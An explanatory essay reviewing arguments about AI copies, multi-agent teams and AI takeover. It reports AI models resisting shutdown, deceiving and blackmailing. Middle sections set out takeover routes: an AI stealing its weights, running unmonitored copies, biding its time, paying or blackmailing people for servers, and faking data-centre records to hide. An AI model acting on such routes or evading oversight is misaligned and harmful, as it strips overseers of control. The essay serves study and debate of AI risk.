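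Competition could then favour groups whose members accept deletion. If wages had fallen almost to the cost of running an upload, even a modest gain in productivity would let such a group outbid self-concerned uploads for hardware. Shulman also imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a first strike but would lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. This would be a disaster for self-concerned individuals, but a superorganism could treat the losses as routine deletions and soon replace its members by building new hardware with the resources it won in the war.

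The legal philosopher John Danaher doubted that self-interest would vanish so easily. In a 2013 commentary on Sotala's paper, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he suggested that some capacity for self-interest might be useful to any superintelligent machine, and noted that cooperation is imperfect even in ant colonies. Whether digital minds would be self-interested depends on how they come about. Humans and ants evolved interests of their own because individuals or their genes competed. Developers choose what to reward when they train an AI, though they may not get exactly the goals they wanted.

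### Same weights, different goals

Copies with the same weights tend to respond alike to the same input, but in practice they rarely receive the same input. If a buyer and a seller each use a copy of one model to negotiate, one copy will try to lower the price and the other to raise it. Even identical goals can produce conflict when each copy's goal refers to itself. For example, two copies that each aim to keep themselves running will compete for the last free chip. Two copies that aim to get the same bridge built will not compete in this way.

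The copies do share whatever values training has put into their weights. They would be a copy clan in Bostrom's sense only if those values included a common goal that outweighed their separate instructions. Training could give a model such a goal by accident, but copying alone does not guarantee one.

Copies can also diverge because their memories differ. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) cites a finding that agents' pictures of their surroundings overlapped by only 34 per cent after ten interactions. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that work for different people and keep information private. Some of these failures occur only under those conditions, including cases where an agent never discovers what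 another can do.

However, agents can cooperate without a common plan. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store for notes, which he presented to each agent as its own scratch space. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one calculation, and no prompt mentioned other agents. A model's agents coordinated if they wrote down their intermediate results and later checked the store again. Whether they checked again, and so whether they cooperated, depended on one ordinary instruction, "check your workspace again before submitting". Abrahamsson recommends that operators separate and log any memory that agents share.

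### Shared errors

Even when copies agree on a goal, their similarity can be a disadvantage because they can all make the same errors. Suppose that 1,000 advisers each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The majority is almost certain to be right if their errors are independent, but has only a 60 per cent chance of being right if they are copies that all make the same errors.

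Real copies fall somewhere in between, because language models choose their words with some randomness. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *ρ*, then averaging the estimates of *n* copies reduces error about as much as averaging this number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

A thousand copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are about as useful as ten independent advisers, and adding a million more would hardly help. Voting can correct a random error in one copy but not a false belief that training gave to all of them.

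Discussion among agents can make their answers worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which the agents' criticism of one another suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, agents working in sequence produced a confident forecast because the later ones did not check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These individual cases do not show how often such failures happen.

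An operator could reduce shared errors by giving copies different instructions or by mixing models from different developers. But there is less reason to expect a more varied group to have the easy agreement that makes a copy clan powerful.

### Experiments with teams of agents

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks and found that teams of language-model agents often made minimal gains over single agents. The teams should have done much better if copies cooperated as well as Sotala and Bostrom expected. Cemri, Pan and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure in 150 records of agents' work, and a later version of the paper extends the collection to more than 1,600 records. The failures came from the design of the system, agents working at cross purposes and poor checking of results. Agents repeated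 steps, lost track of the conversation, failed to ask for clarification or ignored what another agent had told them. Most of these problems are also familiar in human workplaces.

To measure when teams help, Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations. In one kind, the agents worked independently and the system simply joined their results. In the other three, a coordinating agent directed the work, the agents debated as equals, or the team combined both methods. Every arrangement had a similar total computing budget, so a single agent could take more steps than any one member of a team.

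| Task | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read regulatory filings while others look into different parts of the question, and a coordinating agent raised the average score from 0.35 to 0.63. In the crafting game, agents do best with a short chain of steps that each depend on the last. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and finished. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The team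 used much of its budget on messages.

Teams that checked their work wasted less effort. One measure of how errors multiply, which estimates the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under a coordinator. The effect on results was smaller, with the rate of failed tasks rising only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Better models leave fewer errors for teammates to correct, but the overhead of coordination remains. The strongest models in the main experiment, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind the leading models of late 2026, though the same arrangements of agents also tended to do best with newer models the researchers tested. Their statistical model explains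 only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the combinations they had held back to test it.

Kim and colleagues tested whether it helps to divide a fixed amount of computing among several agents. Bostrom's copy clan need not share a fixed budget, because an operator with spare chips can give every new copy a full budget of its own. Full budgets should make teams perform better on work that can be divided, such as the financial analysis, but would help little with the wall, which one agent can finish in three steps.

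## How the advantages are used in takeover arguments, and the objections

A machine can have large advantages over people without endangering them, as a pocket calculator does. In his 2013 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher set out what else an argument for catastrophe needs:

1. If something is vastly more powerful than humanity and has goals that conflict with human goals, doom is likely to follow.
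2. Any AI of greater than human intelligence is likely to be vastly more powerful than humanity.
3. Any such AI is likely to have goals that conflict with human goals.
4. Therefore, if people create such an AI, doom is likely to follow.

Sotala's advantages support only the second premise. Danaher thought they made a reasonably powerful case, but added that the advantages must be "of the right kind". A program that drafts contracts a hundred times as fast as any lawyer has an advantage over lawyers, but that speed would not help it resist a shutdown.

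The probabilities of the argument's steps also multiply. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the AI is vastly more powerful than humans, a 70 per cent chance that its goals then conflict with theirs, and a 70 per cent chance that doom follows if both are true. The chance of doom is then about 34 per cent, which is alarming but not "likely".

Writers have tried to connect the advantages to a loss of human control in three main ways. AI might improve itself until it is far more intelligent than people, it might outnumber them, or it might take over their work without attacking anyone.

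### Becoming far more intelligent

Bostrom expects self-improvement to turn the advantages of software into superintelligence. Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, gives his formula for how fast an AI improves:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is the difficulty of making the next improvement. At first, human developers supply most of the effort. After a "crossover point", the AI supplies most of it, and each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. One project might then pull far enough ahead of the others to gain a decisive advantage, one large enough to overcome all human opposition. Bostrom also argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that most goals give an AI reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. For example, an AI whose only goal was to count blades of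 grass would still have a reason to stop people from turning it off.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may give AI a decisive advantage, because groups of people, such as the Spanish conquistadors, have often used fairly small leads in technology and planning to dominate others. But the conquistadors also had many local allies and benefited from epidemics, so technology and planning may not have been enough on their own.

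How fast an AI can improve itself depends on recalcitrance, meaning how hard it is to make the AI more intelligent. Suppose the AI's effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows at a steady rate. If recalcitrance rises faster still, growth slows.

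Brundage reports several reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, including Hanson's argument that intelligence is only a name for doing many mental tasks well with many good modules, so "there's no one place to improve it" and no single project is likely to leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson's earlier *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) makes the more general point that repeated improvements to one part of a complex system bring smaller and smaller gains to the whole. For example, a computer may double in power every couple of years, but someone using it for word processing barely notices. Hanson still expects machines that can do most mental work to make the economy double in months or less, but he doubts that one project would capture the gains.

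The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress much faster. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested in 2015 that growing complexity might impose the same limit on AI as on human intelligence, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their bigger brains. He has since written about the danger from AI, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites him among writers who describe AI rapidly seizing control.

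These doubts date from before the rise of large language models. Amodei reports that AI has improved smoothly for a decade and has not yet hit a limit. The AI Futures Project roughly infers that AI made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast in autumn 2026, which allows a crude check on Bostrom's crossover point. If the pace without AI is set at 1, AI accounted for 0.7 ÷ 1.7, or about 40 per cent, of the actual pace. That is not far short of the crossover, though people still directed the work and the inference is fragile.

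Even a superintelligence would have to turn its ability into power. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which an AI called Sable steals its own weights, runs an unmonitored copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Sable then improves itself further and invents microscopic factories that reproduce themselves. Kraus points out that people could make each step harder. If a model began to think in a language its developers couldn't read, they could treat that as a warning. They could also guard its weights better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could check everything the AI wrote for signs of scheming.

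Kraus also doubts that a superintelligence could develop new weapons quickly, because experiments take time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would simulate what it could and extract far more from existing data than people do. It would also design its technology to work despite uncertainties, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up research, but thinks that self-replicating factories might still be very hard to invent, especially for an AI only moderately better than people. Nobody knows how much of the knowledge needed to invent such technology is already in existing data.

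### Outnumbering people

Karnofsky tries to do without superintelligence. In his Cold Takes post, he asks readers to suppose that AIs with roughly human abilities coordinate to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason", and considers whether they would succeed. He thinks they could, in roughly this way:

1. A developer runs a huge number of copies on the chips it used for training. The copies earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware.
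2. Companies put AIs to work throughout the economy because it is profitable, perhaps even in control of robots and weapons.
3. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity, as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that would fail.
4. They acquire a "headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories without the risk of shutdown.
5. From there, they build enough weapons or break into enough computer systems to defeat everyone else.

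Building few AIs might not be safer. Karnofsky argues that a single AI could then copy itself with little competition for server space.

His estimate of several hundred million copies looks far too high for the first step, since training runs have turned out much smaller than he assumed. His conclusion may still be plausible, but it may not depend on having so many copies. Hundreds of millions of new workers would be hard to use. Someone would have to divide up the work and prevent duplication, and new medicines and machines would still need prototypes, trials and regulatory approval.

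International rivalry might matter more than the number of AI copies. If the United States and China each came to see AI as a matter of national survival, they might build fortified research sites with their own power supplies and put AIs to work on drones, mining and surveillance. The AIs could then use a government-built site as their headquarters, and far fewer copies might be enough to do so.

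One objection is that people could switch off the data centres. Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder, but expects a large population of AIs to find ways around it. They could persuade, pay or blackmail people to rent servers for them. They could exploit security holes to make a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work. An AI headquarters might also become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

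Sotala considered whether a digital mind could spread to hacked computers. One study he cites found botnets, networks of hijacked machines, with as many as 350,000 members. He assumed that future personal computers would be a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012 and that a mind would need 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, so a botnet of that size could run about 12,000 copies. Today's leading models are poorly suited to this because their weights are too large for an ordinary computer's memory, and splitting a model among many homes would add internet delays to every token. An escaped AI would do better to hide in a data centre by faking the centre's records, which is a more serious danger than a botnet.

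Human dependence might protect AIs even better than hiding does. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that an AI people have built into their daily operations is more likely to survive than one that is simple to deactivate, whether or not it wants to survive. A government able to cut the power might still be unwilling to do so if that would also shut down hospitals and banks.

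Other AIs might also prevent a takeover. Kraus notes that billions of capable AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence does, and that many of them, like many people, might oppose any single agent that tried to seize control. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or governments would not help if the AIs on every side had different goals from people and were willing to work together. The outcome would then depend on how many AIs there were, and what resources they had, compared with humans. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to collude and exclude people, because nobody would know how to steer any of them well enough. Kraus answers that alignment, the work of giving AIs the goals people intend, might not need to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

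Karnofsky's reply depends on his assumption that the AIs would work together. Even copies with the same weights need not share a goal, and teams of agents often interfere with each other's work, although agents have also coordinated without being asked to. AIs from rival developers would have less in common, and the plot could fail if even a few AIs reported it.

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* gives another reason to doubt a revolt. Short people could in principle kill all the tall people tonight, but they know that blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. Wars and revolts are more common between groups that live apart. Hanson therefore recommended letting uploads live, work and trade with everyone else, and warned against treating them as property. He added that a similar argument applies to AIs capable of wanting to revolt. But short and tall people have similar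 abilities and need each other, whereas AIs that no longer needed people would have less to lose by revolting.

People might see warning signs and act on them. Karnofsky expects some warnings but compares the situation to civil wars, in which people can quickly go from peace to fighting once they see a chance to win together. Kraus thinks that job losses, scams and attacks involving AI could alarm the public long before superintelligence arrives. Kraus also finds it implausible that Sable's developers do no real safety testing and that nobody suspects an AI of causing the pandemic.

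### Displacing people without an attack

AI could also push people aside simply by working for less. Hanson explained to Gizmodo how far wages would fall for ems, his name for uploads:

wage = cost of hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + a small extra payoff

An em (an emulated human brain) needs to earn only enough above its running costs to bring two productive ems into competition for the job. If training an em as a tax accountant costs $10 million and 100,000 copies share that cost, each needs to recover only $100. A human accountant must then compete with ems whose work costs little more than the computing, though scarce chips keep the price of computing high for now.

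Human wages may rise before they fall as machines improve. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson models machines that at first do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. Cheaper cars, for example, raised the pay of car designers and lowered that of saddle makers. Once machines can do most jobs, the loss of work can outweigh this gain and push wages down.

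Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows the effect with a standard economic model in which output is

*Y* = *A* × *L*<sup>*a*</sup> × *K*<sup>*b*</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour and *K* is physical capital such as factories and roads. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds:

wage = *a* × *A* × *L*<sup>*a*−1</sup> × *K*<sup>*b*</sup>

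Because *a* is less than 1, adding workers lowers wages if nothing else changes. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, AIs that increased the labour supply tenfold would cut wages by 60 per cent. A tenfold increase in capital, or technology about 2.5 times as productive, would cancel the loss. AI might well provide both, so Barnett thinks wages could hold up or rise for many years. But technology cannot improve forever, and investment cannot create more land. In the long run, land that could grow food might earn more as a site for computers.

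Barnett guesses that human wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100 years. He also answers the objection that people would still have a comparative advantage at something, meaning the work at which they are least inferior to AI. Comparative advantage implies that people and AIs can both gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that buys enough food.

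Low wages need not mean poverty. Hanson expects people who own land or businesses to grow rich as the economy grows, and a small part of that wealth could support everyone comfortably. A 2016 critique of his book *The Age of Em* (2016) on the economics site Econlib argues that it is therefore misleading for him to describe robots as "dominating" the world, because workers do not dominate the shareholders they work for. This comparison holds only while people own a good share of the capital and courts and governments protect their ownership.

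*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work. Employers pay wages that people then spend, and states educate and represent citizens whose taxes and military service they need. AI could remove that dependence, and with it a reason for these systems to serve people. A company can copy an AI but not a human expert, so companies that insist on human workers may lose to those that don't. People who expect AI to take a job may also stop training for it, leaving employers with fewer qualified people and more need for AI.

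Losses in one area could then spread to others. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies made rich by AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion. People might stay comfortable while losing influence over the economy's direction, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI do what its designer intends would not be enough, since a perfectly obedient AI could still help a company replace its staff.

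Hendrycks argues that competition would change the AIs too. Natural selection needs variation among individuals, resemblance between generations, and some variants that spread faster than others. AI products already meet all three conditions. A company whose AI follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" may outperform one whose AI never breaks the law, and competitors would then copy the more successful design. Hendrycks calls the result selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps an AI spread at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends it. Developers can copy and modify AIs so quickly that many AI generations could pass within one human generation.

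Some of his comparisons are exaggerated. He supposes that AIs could think a million times as fast as people, fitting 11 days of thought into each second, while the fastest service of 2026 runs at perhaps 140 times human speed. Kraus points out that developers have more control over AI than anyone had over evolution, and that their companies have to obey laws. Buyers also have reason to replace an AI that cheats them, if they notice. Hendrycks accepts that worldwide coordination could hold back selection, but doubts that competing companies and countries would manage it. But the more AIs differ and compete, the less reason there is to expect them to act together as Karnofsky describes.

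James Bach's objection that organisations are already more powerful than any person also applies here, since people have lived alongside companies and states for centuries. Sotala answered that organisations lack most of a digital mind's advantages. He added that rules such as peer review can reduce bias, but working in a group can also create it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests another answer. Human organisations depend on the cooperation of their members, who can strike, resign or refuse an order. A company or army staffed by AI copies would not face that limit.

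Institutions may also adopt AI slowly. Hanson noted in 1994 that every job is a little different, that workers learn most of their job from colleagues, and that most physical processes run at human speed. Slow adoption would give people more time to respond, but it would not rule out gradual disempowerment.

Jedlička objects that people would fight back. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the protest, conflict and changes of attitude that have shaped earlier technologies. People's expectations can change events, as when customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of advanced AI could therefore disrupt society before the AI arrives. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect the companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth against that resistance.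 Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a less smooth course than Kulveit and colleagues describe, with possible reversals, but he does not show that resistance would succeed.

### Whether AIs would try to take over

AI could displace humans without being hostile, but Bostrom's and Karnofsky's scenarios require hostile AI. Amodei thinks his imagined country of AI geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He considers the geniuses' lack of bodies the best counterargument, but answers that they could control existing robots and vehicles or design new ones, and that people already act on behalf of others they have never met. He thinks the key question is whether AIs would choose to take over.

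He rejects the view that they could not, because models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated despite their training. He also rejects the view that training will inevitably make them seek power. That prediction usually assumes a model has one narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers find that models absorb a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from their training text.

Amodei worries that a model could become destructive in a way nobody predicted. It might imitate the rebellious AIs of science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves extinction for how it treats animals. Because models can behave differently in different circumstances, developers might not find the problem in testing.
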